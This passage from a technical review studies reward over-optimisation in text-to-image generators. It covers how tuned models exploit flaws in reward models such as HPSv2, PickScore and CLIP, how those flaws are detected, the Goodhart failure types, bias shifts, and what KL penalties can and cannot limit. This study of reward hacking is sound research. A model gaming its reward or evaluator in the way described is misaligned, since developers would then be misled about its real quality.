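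The comparison was not entirely even, though, because the reinforcement-learning run, unlike DRaFT as Clark and colleagues describe it, also trained on ordinary captioned images to limit over-optimisation. RAFT, which repeatedly retrains a generator on its own highest-scoring images and uses no reward gradients, came last.

The hypothesis has a plausible mechanism. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images with alterations that people barely notice but that change the classifier's answer. Attackers can find these alterations by following the classifier's gradient, and gradient-based tuning follows a reward model's gradient in the same way.

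Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, looked for this effect while tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT. They measured the reward's sharpness, which they defined as how far an image's score could fall after a very small change to the image. When sharpness was higher, scores tended to be lower on two held-out reward models, PickScore (correlation −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). These measurements come from successive points in training, so sharpness and the held-out scores could simply have both been changing with time.

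Stronger evidence is that results improved when the gradient was taken from a slightly worsened version of the image and of the weights. On one set of prompts, this change raised AlignProp's ImageReward score from 0.032 to 0.528. But Kim and Sim did not test reinforcement learning, and ordinary ReFL raised both held-out scores well above the untuned generator's. Gradient methods evidently differ a good deal from one another.

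*ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) compared the two approaches more directly, using the same reward, starting weights and training budget for both. It trained a generator to produce images in fewer steps, rewarding similarity to the images made with the full number of steps. It judged the results by FID, which compares a collection of generated images with real ones (lower is better).

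With five steps, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an FID of 31.5 before this training. When the reward was CLIP similarity between the two generators' images, reinforcement learning improved the FID to 27.4, while direct gradients left it almost unchanged at 31.8. The gap narrowed when the reward combined four measures of similarity, with reinforcement learning reaching 26.4 and direct gradients 29.6. Reinforcement learning also did better on a second generator, though the differences there were smaller relative to the variation between runs.

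This favours the hypothesis but doesn't settle it. The reward was not a human-preference score. The gradient runs used a deterministic sampler and passed gradients back through only some of the steps. A worse FID could come from poor optimisation rather than exploiting the reward.

Tighkhorshid and colleagues also point out that both approaches estimate the same gradient on average when they use the same random sampler. Reinforcement learning estimates it from the scores of sampled images, so a tiny pattern that raises the score has little influence if the sampling noise usually destroys it. This can make the generator slower to exploit a flaw in the reward, but it doesn't remove the incentive. In their reinforcement-learning runs, the reward kept rising after image quality had stopped improving, and artefacts eventually appeared.

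Other reinforcement-learning studies have also found that generators exploit their rewards. Hong and colleagues saw this with a wide range of rewards. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes generators that repeated styles and colours under preference rewards, and omitted or simplified backgrounds when the reward was an automatic check of the image's contents.

Gradient methods therefore probably start exploiting a reward model's errors soonest, mainly because they get so much information from each image. It is less certain whether they do more damage to the images for the same gain in score. A fair test would use the same protections against over-optimisation in every run, stop each method at the same score, and have people judge the images. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of DRaFT with reinforcement learning comes closest to this test.

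Developers can also optimise the starting noise or the prompt while the weights stay frozen. Clark and colleagues tried both as baselines. For the noise, they used DOODL, which passes the reward gradient back to each image's starting noise. Using 20 updates made generation about 60 times slower. For the prompt, they searched for wording to raise the LAION aesthetic score of animal pictures. The original prompts gave only the animal's name, and the best wording they found asked for "a stunning beautiful oil painting" of the animal, with cinematic lighting.

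## What over-optimisation does to images, and how it is detected

The reward score used for tuning can't reveal over-optimisation, and people can't rate every image. Most studies therefore check the results with other automatic measures, which also have faults.

### Checking one reward model with another

The easiest check is to score the images with a reward model that wasn't used in training. A developer who tunes a generator on HPSv2, for example, can also measure PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP similarity. If only the HPSv2 score rises, the generator has probably learned to exploit errors specific to HPSv2.

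Checking one score against another works only if the models make different errors. Suppose two scores each miss a flaw 30 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 9 per cent of the time, but if they always err together, both miss it 30 per cent of the time and the second score catches nothing the first missed. HPSv2, PickScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor are all built on CLIP. If CLIP produces almost the same vector for a normal hand and a hand with six fingers, all three are likely to miss the extra finger.

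In *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models*, Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) provide a good test of how the scores move together. They tuned SD-Turbo, which produces an image in one step. For each prompt, the generator made 24 images and a reward model ranked them. Training then moved the generator towards the features of higher-ranked images and away from those of lower-ranked ones, while a second term pulled it back towards the original generator. They repeated this with seven rewards and measured each tuned generator on five scores. The table shows PickScore, CLIP similarity and HPSv2 multiplied by 100, and ImageReward multiplied by 10.

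| Reward used in training | CLIP similarity | HPSv2 | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SD-Turbo) | 26.47 | 35.80 | 21.88 | 5.75 | 6.054 |
| PickScore | 26.28 | 35.24 | 23.40 | 10.09 | 6.390 |
| CLIP similarity | 28.62 | 36.82 | 21.04 | 3.31 | 5.491 |
| HPSv2 | 27.82 | 39.42 | 21.13 | 5.60 | 5.396 |
| ImageReward | 23.98 | 32.56 | 21.54 | 16.25 | 6.314 |
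| CLIP + PickScore | 28.60 | 37.36 | 23.01 | 10.08 | 6.328 |
| Aesthetic + PickScore | 23.61 | 31.38 | 22.78 | 8.51 | 7.429 |
| CLIP + aesthetic + PickScore | 27.18 | 35.08 | 22.94 | 10.70 | 7.064 |

CLIP similarity moved in the same direction as HPSv2 in six of the seven runs, but in the same direction as ImageReward, which starts from a different network, in only two. In the run tuned on HPSv2, CLIP similarity rose from 26.47 to 27.82, while PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score all fell. A developer who checked only CLIP similarity might conclude that tuning had made the images match their prompts better.

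PickScore fell when the reward was HPSv2, even though both were trained from the same CLIP model, so the human choices used to train them also affect the scores. The table doesn't include human judgements, so it can't show which score was right.

Tuning on PickScore alone barely changed CLIP similarity, but adding the aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt, lowered it from 26.47 to 23.61. The drop could come from drift away from the prompt or from extra detail, which lowers CLIP similarity even when everything the user asked for is present. ImageReward rose from 5.75 to 8.51 in the same run, so the scores give conflicting evidence about whether the images got worse.

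Adding CLIP similarity to the reward brought the similarity score back up to 27.18. This is weak evidence that the images had become faithful to their prompts again, because an optimiser can raise the score by exploiting CLIP's errors. When CLIP similarity was the only reward, it rose by more than two points while PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score fell.

For the same reason, CLIP similarity alone is a poor test of a CLIP-based penalty. A penalty for low CLIP similarity optimises that score directly. A penalty that keeps the prompt's CLIP embedding near its original value optimises it less directly, but the embedding and the score still come from closely related networks. A better test would use a judge that doesn't depend on CLIP, and some human ratings.

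Large vision-language models, which can read a prompt and answer questions about an image, are a common choice of judge. Jiang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL to compare images from their method with images from DRaFT, which follows the reward's gradient. On SDXL-Turbo, DRaFT scored higher on both PickScore (24.45 against 23.66) and ImageReward (12.70 against 12.46), but its images tended to have visible artefacts, and Qwen3-VL preferred the other method's images more often. The ImageReward score didn't reveal the artefacts, even though ImageReward was held out and doesn't use CLIP. Jiang and colleagues instructed Qwen3-VL to penalise malformed bodies and fused objects, and not to choose an image merely for being sharper or more saturated. However, they wrote those instructions themselves, and one of the two methods being compared was their own.

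Vision-language judges also disagree with one another. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, researchers tuned FLUX.2-dev on a preference reward alone, either PickScore or their own reward model, and compared each version with the original generator. Gemini 3.5 Flash favoured the PickScore version over the original in 46.1 per cent of comparisons and the other version in 50.7 per cent. GPT-5.4 favoured them in 51.7 and 41.7 per cent respectively. The researchers had also used Gemini to choose the best of five saved versions from each run, so its percentages are probably somewhat too high.

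### Checking what is in the picture

Other measures test for specific content. GenEval, the best known, has 553 simple prompts. An object detector draws a box around each object in the generated images, and the test works out relative positions from the boxes. It relies on CLIP to identify colours after masking the background.

GenEval has become less reliable as generators have changed. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgements of images from eight generators. GenEval scored Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 44.8 per cent, close to the 42.5 per cent of its images that people judged correct. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the GenEval score was 75.4 per cent, while people judged 93.1 per cent of the images correct. GenEval's detector was trained on an older collection of photographs, in which dining tables usually appear from above or surrounded by chairs,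 and it failed to find a table in a newer generator's image. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong and judged 190 of them correct.

A tuned generator's GenEval score can fall because the objects are missing from its images, or because it draws them in a style that GenEval's detector doesn't recognise. This makes it harder to use GenEval to detect over-optimisation.

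Question-answering checks are more flexible. VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows the whole prompt. TIFA and DSG (Davidsonian Scene Graph) first use a language model to split the prompt into smaller questions. For "a brown dog chasing a white cat", these might be whether there is a dog, whether it is brown and whether it is chasing a cat. DSG also records which questions depend on others, since the dog's colour is irrelevant if there is no dog.

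Kamath and colleagues tested such checks on a harder set of their own prompts, with the same vision-language model answering the questions. VQAScore ranked a correct image above an incorrect one about 92.4 per cent of the time, and TIFA 91.6 per cent. Their own method, which combines the probabilities for the separate parts of the prompt, reached 94.5 per cent. *DynEval* (2026), however, gives examples in which TIFA misjudges how well an image matches its prompt and another automatic evaluator struggles with counting and with words such as "without".

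Questions taken from the prompt also tend to miss things the generator adds. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models* gives the example of a prompt for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator tuned partly on a question-answering reward added a solid wooden horse on the table. The horse makes it easier to answer "yes" when asked whether the picture contains toys, but it contradicts the prompt.

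Researchers can look directly for things a generator adds to an image unprompted. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) describes a test with four yes-or-no questions, used for every prompt, about visual styles nobody requested. The study also used a second judge, from a different model family, for its ordinary prompt questions.

Some changes become clear only when an image is compared with the original generator's. The researchers who tuned FLUX.2-dev examined 205 failures from one of their better versions and found two recurring problems. The generator added garbled lettering that the prompt hadn't requested, and it replaced requested illustration styles with photorealism. Garbled lettering is obvious in a single picture, but it is harder to tell whether a storybook illustration is too photographic. The researchers therefore had a vision-language model compare each image with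 one the untuned generator had made for the same prompt.

Human raters remain the best check, but their answers depend on what they are asked. Kamath and colleagues asked separately whether each image matched its prompt and whether its objects were well formed, so that an image's looks would not influence ratings of how well it matched the prompt. Three people rated each image, and all three agreed in 85 per cent of cases. Asking only which image someone prefers would combine the two judgements, as the training data for many reward models does.

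### One generator, four rewards

Hong and colleagues used many of these measures at once. They tuned Janus-Pro-1B, which builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence, instead of removing noise. They gave it one of four rewards:

- HPS, the human-preference score
- Grounding DINO, an object detector
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
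- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Training lasted about 3,000 steps, during which the images were scored on eight measures. With HPS as the reward, HPS and the aesthetic score rose, while the scores for correct objects and for matching the prompt fell. Results with this reward began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. With Grounding DINO or ORM, the score used as the reward rose, but HPS, the aesthetic score and a separate measure of image quality fell. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains but only partly prevented the damage.

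PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, a general-purpose judge, did not rise consistently with any of the rewards. Checking the HPS run with PickScore would therefore have given a developer some warning, even though HPS and PickScore share a CLIP network. A developer who relied on the aesthetic score would have been falsely reassured.

The images matched these trends. Optimising for HPS produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, while optimising for Grounding DINO and ORM produced simple scenes with the requested objects in the middle. All four rewards led to distorted structures, including a human body blended with a bear's head.

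The WISE benchmark uses prompts that require some knowledge. For example, a prompt for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o rates how consistent each image is with the prompt and how realistic it looks. The 1B generator's consistency rose from 0.242 to 0.296 after HPS training, although the other measures had shown it getting worse at following prompts. When Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment on the larger Janus-Pro-7B, HPS training lowered consistency.

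| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |

A likely explanation is that the smaller generator's images were so poor that a general improvement in quality made their subjects easier to recognise, while the larger generator had less to gain in this way. On a second benchmark, HPS training left the 1B generator's prompt-matching score almost unchanged (0.506 to 0.507) but lowered the 7B generator's (0.542 to 0.521), which is consistent with this explanation.

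The same reward can therefore improve a weak generator's prompt-following on one benchmark and worsen it on another, while worsening a stronger generator's prompt-following on both. Whether HPS training damages fidelity depends on the generator, the measure and the stage of training.

### Scores that miss broken images

To find out why none of the rewards prevented distorted objects, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but only one had visible artefacts. A reliable score should be higher for the clean image. In the accuracy column, a tie counts as half a correct answer.

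| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |

HPS was right 108 times out of 202, which is consistent with guessing. Random guesses would get between 87 and 115 right about 95 per cent of the time. The aesthetic score was right only 84 times, which is below that range, so it appears to favour the flawed images, possibly because they were more colourful or detailed.

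Grounding DINO and ORM, by contrast, gave the two images the same score in about 70 per cent of pairs. When the scores differed, the clean image scored higher about three-quarters of the time. If a detector is checking for a handbag and a toaster, it only has to find both, so a misshapen handbag need not lower the score.

In one pair, the prompt was for a handbag to the left of a toaster. HPS was 0.227 for the clean image and 0.290 for the flawed one. ORM also scored the flawed image higher, while Grounding DINO gave both 0.9. Averaging the three scores would rank the flawed image higher, so combining rewards doesn't help when none of them detects the problem. To address this, Hong and colleagues added a reward trained to detect artefacts.

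The sample is small, and people selected the pairs to show a clear contrast, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary images. They do show that tuning a generator on HPS does little to discourage this kind of damage.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

These failures have more than one cause. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four types of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They note that these often occur together.

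**Regressional** failure comes from noise in the score. In the simplest model,

score = true quality + random error

Choosing the image with the highest score favours high quality, but it also favours errors that raise the score. If quality and error follow independent bell curves of equal width, an image that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point above average in quality. The winner of best-of-16 selection is therefore usually worse than its score suggests, though still better than a random choice.

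This kind of failure can be much worse if large errors are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a bell curve. If extreme errors are more common than extreme quality, in a precise mathematical sense, quality can fall as scores rise among the top-scoring images. A reward model that occasionally gives a huge score to a meaningless pattern would have this problem.

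The hallway example, in which HPSv3 scored a colour image above the black-and-white one requested, fits the simple model poorly because the error isn't random. The score depends on colourfulness even when the prompt rules it out. Manheim and Garrabrant note that regressional failure can be worse when, as here, something unrelated to the goal also affects the measure.

**Extremal** failure happens when optimisation moves beyond the range in which the score and quality were related. Among ordinary images, slightly more vivid colours may well look better. A reward model that learns this can keep raising the score as the colours become garish, because garish images were rare in its training data. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal failure does not occur with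 typical outputs. Not all over-saturation is extremal, though, because a reward model may already overrate vivid colours in ordinary images.

**Causal** failure happens when someone changes the measure without changing what made it a good sign of quality. Strong generators tend to make images that are both attractive and faithful to the prompt, so a reward model can learn to treat attractiveness as a sign of fidelity. Tuning can then make images more attractive without making the generator better at following prompts. Gao and colleagues expected causal failure to look much like regressional failure in their language-model experiments, so the shape of a score curve probably won't distinguish the two.

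**Adversarial** failure involves another agent with its own goals. For example, a company might tune its generator to top a public leaderboard that it knows uses HPSv2. The company wants a high rank, while the leaderboard's organisers want to know which generator is best.

The adversarial type of Goodhart failure fits the generator only loosely. Gradient-based tuning can find adversarial examples, but the generator doesn't need a goal of its own for this to happen, and the resulting images are usually closer to extremal failure. Gao and colleagues likewise thought their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

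### When the images become alike

Scoring images one at a time can't detect a loss of variety. If a generator produces the same excellent picture from every starting noise, each copy gets a top score. Human raters who see only one image per prompt will miss the problem too.

To measure variety, researchers can generate several images for the same prompt and compare them in pairs. A simple version is

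variety = average over all pairs of (1 − cos(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)))

where f is a network that turns an image into a vector. The result is zero if all the vectors point the same way. Twenty images give 190 pairs. The choice of network matters here as well, because two pictures that differ in ways CLIP ignores will appear almost identical if f is CLIP.

Less variety is sometimes an improvement. Suppose a prompt asks for a dog in a red hat, and the original generator leaves out the hat half the time. A tuned generator that always includes the hat will probably produce more similar images, but the hatless images it no longer produces were errors. A fairer test would compare variety only among images that satisfy the prompt and use the same guidance strength for both generators, since stronger guidance reduces variety even without tuning.

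In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, images became less varied with the Grounding DINO and ORM rewards, probably because plain backgrounds make objects easier to detect and elaborate ones don't increase the reward.

An average distance can also miss a loss of diversity in a single attribute. Twenty pictures of doctors in twenty different rooms may be far apart by this measure even if every doctor is a white man.

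### Changes to what the prompt leaves open

*Bias at the End of the Score* examines this kind of loss using ReNO, which adjusts an image's starting noise to raise a reward while keeping the generator's weights fixed. The researchers ran ReNO for 100 updates on three fast generators.

To study race and gender, the researchers wanted to start with images of people from a range of groups, using prompts that mentioned neither, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". They searched for starting noise that would make the generator draw, for example, an Asian woman from that prompt. They then raised the reward and classified the person in the image before and after.

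With HPS as the reward, 89.2 per cent of the images that began with a non-White person ended with one classified as White, compared with 76.1 per cent for ImageReward and 36.2 per cent for CLIP similarity. People first classified as White almost always stayed that way. Optimising for ImageReward also changed more than 39 per cent of the women to men.

These results could partly reflect the unusual set-up. The researchers had to search for noise that produced each group, so any further optimisation might have pushed the images back towards the generator's usual output. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because non-White people tended to keep their original classification when the researchers lowered the reward instead of raising it. HPS and ImageReward also ranked images of White people highest in separate sets of closely matched pictures, even when the prompt used a negative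 word such as "dishonest".

The classification used CLIP to find which group of real portraits each generated person most resembled. HPS and one of the other rewards also come from CLIP, so some of the measured change could be a change in how CLIP represents the image. *Bias at the End of the Score* acknowledges that race and gender can't be reduced to visual categories. The researchers also tried classifying skin tone, but lighting and shading affected the results too much.

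The study of sexualisation used prompts that did mention the person's gender, and sometimes race, such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". It used an automatic classifier to detect sexual content, and also measured how much of the visible person was bare skin, excluding the face. PickScore had the largest effect, raising the share of images classified as sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The increase in bare skin was 2.3 times as large for women as for men.

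A penalty based on the prompt would be poor at detecting either change. The prompt and its embedding did not change in these experiments, so any penalty on changes to them would have been zero. A penalty for a poor match between the image and the prompt would do little better, because an image of a White male doctor matches "photo of a doctor" as well as an image of any other doctor. CLIP similarity, the most obvious measure of that match, pushed the images towards White people when used as the reward.

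Prompt penalties could help when a system explicitly adds personal traits to a prompt. If it rewrites "a doctor" as "a handsome male doctor", comparing the two texts can reveal the added words. The comparison is less likely to flag an addition such as "elegant studio portrait", even if the generator associates that phrase with a particular group or style of dress.

A penalty on the starting noise at least targets the right part of the system. However, the changes occurred even though ReNO's own noise penalty was active throughout these experiments, with a weight of 0.01. A stronger penalty might have reduced them, but the study did not vary the weight.

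Detecting such changes requires comparing many images from before and after the optimisation on features that the prompt leaves open. The original generator is an imperfect standard for that comparison. Earlier studies had found that generators already produce a narrow range of people when the prompt doesn't specify who should appear, so the researchers had to search for suitable starting noise. A penalty that kept images close to the original generator's would also preserve that narrow range.

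## When staying close to the original model protects the goal

With a KL penalty on the generator itself, a short formula gives how common each image becomes in the ideal result, for any reward and penalty strength. We can use it to work out which reward model errors the penalty can limit.

### The formula for the best trade-off

Take a single prompt. Let p₀(x) be the probability that the original generator produces image x, p(x) the probability after tuning, and r(x) the image's score. Tuning with a KL penalty tries to maximise

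average score under p − β × KL(p‖p₀)

where β is the penalty's weight and KL(p‖p₀) is the average of log(p(x)/p₀(x)) over the tuned generator's images. The best possible p is

p*(x) = p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the original generator's images. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why p* is the best choice, we can rearrange the formula to get r(x) = β log(p*(x)/p₀(x)) + β log Z and substitute this into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β × KL(p‖p*). Only the KL term depends on p, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at p = p*. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) gives this proof for image generators, and *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) uses the same formula for language models.

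The formula multiplies the odds of one image against another by exp(difference in score/β). In the hallway example, HPSv3 scores the colour image 1.677 points higher than the black-and-white one, so ideal tuning would multiply the colour image's odds against the other by about 5.3 at β = 1 and about 29 at β = 0.5.

If all scores lie between 0 and 1, exp(r/β) is at most exp(1/β) and Z is at least 1, so no image can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the original model. This limit is 2.7 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

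### Rare flaws and common flaws

Suppose 2 per cent of the original generator's images have a flaw, and the reward model scores these images 1 and all others 0. At β = 0.5, the flawed images have a weight of 0.02 × 7.39 = 0.148 and the rest have a weight of 0.98, so the flawed share rises to 0.148/1.128, or about 13 per cent. At β = 0.1, the weights are 441 and 0.98, and more than 99 per cent of images have the flaw.

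The table repeats the calculation for a rarer flaw and a more common one.

| Original share of flawed images | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 7.4 in a million | 148 in a million | 2.2% |
| 2% | 5.3% | 13.1% | 75.2% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 40.5% | 64.9% | 97.4% | Over 99.9% |

At β = 0.2, the penalty keeps the one-in-a-million flaw very rare, but the 2 per cent flaw spreads to three-quarters of the images. A KL penalty therefore limits rare errors but does little about errors that are already common in the original output. Many biases in image reward models favour common features, such as vivid colours and conventionally attractive faces, which an ordinary generator often produces without any tuning.

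The example is extreme because good images score 0. If they scored 0.9, the flaw's advantage would be 0.1, and its share at β = 0.1 would rise from 2 to 5.3 per cent. The result depends on the flaw's advantage divided by β, so β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the score. Multiplying HPSv2 scores by 100, as some studies do, makes the penalty 100 times weaker relative to the score at the same β.

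Gans splits the score into a part that reflects true quality and a spurious part. Each part contributes its own exponential factor to an image's weight, so weakening the penalty amplifies both. If colourfulness accounts for a fifth of a score, a one-unit increase in colourfulness multiplies an image's weight by 1.2 when the penalty strength β is 1 and by 7.4 when β is 0.1. The harm depends on whether the most colourful images are also good.

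### A worked example with five outputs

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* applies the formula to a generator with five possible outputs, so every average is exact. It compares a proxy that overrates the rare outputs d and e with one that overrates output a, which makes up half of the original model's output.

| Output | Original share | True reward | Rare-error proxy | Common-error proxy |
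|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Before tuning, the average true reward is 0.3085. The next table shows how it changes as the penalty weakens.

| β | Rare-error proxy: score | Rare-error proxy: true reward | Common-error proxy: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
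| No tuning | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.415 | 0.281 |
| 0.5 | 0.527 | 0.513 | 0.256 |
| 0.2 | 0.749 | 0.659 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.856 | 0.616 | 0.150 |
| 0.05 | 0.923 | 0.398 | 0.095 |

With the rare-error proxy, true reward first rises because the formula moves probability from the worthless output a to the good output c. It peaks at about 0.666, near β = 0.17, and then falls as d and e gain probability. A developer who chose β well would more than double the true reward.

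With the common-error proxy, true reward falls from the start of optimisation. No value of β improves on the original generator, so the best penalty is one strong enough to keep the generator unchanged.

The example also includes a limited adjustment that stands in for a small change to the prompt. At its largest permitted size, the adjustment gave a true reward of 0.603 with the rare-error proxy but only 0.042 with the common-error proxy. The limit did not protect the true reward when a small change could reach the error.

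The same paper gives a general limit on the damage. If the proxy's error always lies within a range of width M, tuning can change the average error by at most M × √(KL/2). In the 2 per cent example at β = 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.14, so the limit is 0.27, while the actual change is 0.11. Once the divergence reaches 2, the limit is no longer useful, because it equals M and the average error can never change by more than that.

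### A test on a real generator

If the reward is 1 for a correct image and 0 for an incorrect one, the formula predicts that tuning will raise the log-odds of a correct image by the same amount, 1/β, for every prompt. The log-odds are log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the share of correct images for a prompt.

Bhatnagar tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a public version of it tuned on GenEval's checks with Flow-GRPO and a small KL penalty. Both versions made 32 images for each of 398 new prompts. An image counted as correct only if a vision-language model and an object detector both passed it.

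After tuning, the log-odds of a correct image rose by 1.80 on average, which multiplies the odds by about six. The rise varied greatly between prompts, and random variation in the samples could not explain 69 per cent of the differences. Applying a rise of 1.80 to every prompt predicts that 61.5 per cent of the tuned generator's images would be correct, but 68.0 per cent were. The estimation method explains only part of this 6.5-point gap, since the prediction fell short by 1.7 points in simulations where every prompt had the same rise. The rise also tended to be larger for prompts that the original generator handled badly.

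This doesn't contradict the mathematics, because real training differs from the ideal case. Flow-GRPO penalises each denoising step instead of the distribution of finished images, its GenEval reward gives partial credit, and training stops before reaching the optimum. Still, the result suggests that developers can't rely on exp(1/β) to predict how much more common a particular kind of image will become. Bhatnagar measured correct images, but a flaw that the reward model scores highly could also spread unevenly across prompts.

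Best-of-N selection is a useful comparison because it can only return images the original generator makes. Bhatnagar had a vision-language model pick one of 16 original images for each prompt, and people compared the choice with a single image from the tuned generator. They judged the selected image correct for 70.4 per cent of prompts and the tuned generator's image correct for 75.9 per cent. In a second check, planned in advance, the figures were 71.1 and 77.6 per cent.

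The gap came from the 79 prompts that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another. On these, the tuned generator led by 37 points in the first check and 39 in the second, while the two methods were about equal on the other 319 prompts. A person looking through up to eight images from the original model found a correct one for only 52 per cent of the position prompts, whereas a single image from the tuned generator was correct for 92 per cent.

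The tuned generator also solved 20 prompts that the original had failed to solve in 128 attempts. The original solved ten of those prompts when given 1,024 attempts. Reinforcement learning had therefore turned some very rare successes into common ones, even with a KL penalty. A run without the penalty did worse on the same prompts, although the two runs may have differed in other ways.

Selection also keeps more variety. By one measure, 32 images from the original generator for the same prompt amounted to 4.3 clearly different pictures, compared with 3.1 for the tuned generator.

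The automatic judges gave misleading comparisons. In the first check, the object detector measured a gap about twice as large as the one people saw, while the vision-language judge measured almost none. The detector resembled the reward used in tuning, and the vision-language judge resembled the model that had picked the images.

### Earlier measurements on language models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues experimented with GPT-3 language models, using a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion. They fitted the best-of-n curve to results for n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results for n up to 60,000.

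Their reinforcement-learning curve is R = d(α − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and b are fitted constants. It peaks at d = exp(α/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(α/b), about 2.7 times as far. The whole gain therefore disappears at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n.

Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from the original, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for a similar gain. A divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be too large or needlessly small for another. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can move a long way in directions that don't affect the reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially.

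In models trained with KL penalties of different strengths, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from the original. A stronger penalty made the score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would. At the same distance, penalised models had higher proxy scores but no measurable improvement in gold score.

The five-output example suggests why. Changing β moves the ideal solution along a single path from the original generator towards the highest-scoring output. An unpenalised run that follows a similar path can reach the same point if it stops in time, but real training may not follow that path. Gao and colleagues' algorithm also limited the size of each update, so even the runs without an explicit KL penalty were somewhat constrained.

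Later work supports the general shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold measure and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Aouad and colleagues avoided the complications of training by applying the KL formula directly, reweighting 8,192 sampled answers per prompt. As they increased the number of comparisons used to build the proxy from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score rose at the slow rate their theory predicts, both for this method and for best-of-N. In their theory, the useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a hundred times as much data would justify only about 4.6 more units of divergence.

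### When extreme scores are too common

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally gives enormous scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed scores, where the chance of an extreme score falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, so only one output in a billion scores above 1,000. If tuning makes such outputs 1 per cent of the total, the average score rises by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence from the original model of only 0.15. Making one output in 100,000 score above a million raises the average by at least as much, with a divergence of about 0.0003. The divergence needed for this gain keeps shrinking as the threshold rises.

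If the chance of a score above t were instead exp(−t), which isn't heavy-tailed, each of these changes would cost about 10.

A model can therefore get a huge average score while almost all of its outputs stay the same. If true quality isn't heavy-tailed too, its average hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Their proof shows that such solutions exist, but whether training reaches one depends on the optimiser.

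The theorem doesn't apply to CLIP similarity, which is a cosine and so always lies between −1 and 1. Changing 1 per cent of the images can therefore raise the average by at most 0.02. With a KL divergence of 0.0003, the largest possible gain is about 0.024, and this limit shrinks to zero as the divergence does. The same holds for HPSv2, which is also a cosine.

ImageReward and HPSv3 have no such built-in ceiling, though their scores still have a maximum because a generator with a fixed image size can produce only a finite number of images. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a score as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and its distribution follows a heavy-tailed curve up to those values.

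They looked for heavy tails in two language reward models and mostly found light ones, although one result on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. Using the best text they found for 1 per cent of outputs would have raised the average reward by only about 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35. They did not test image reward models.

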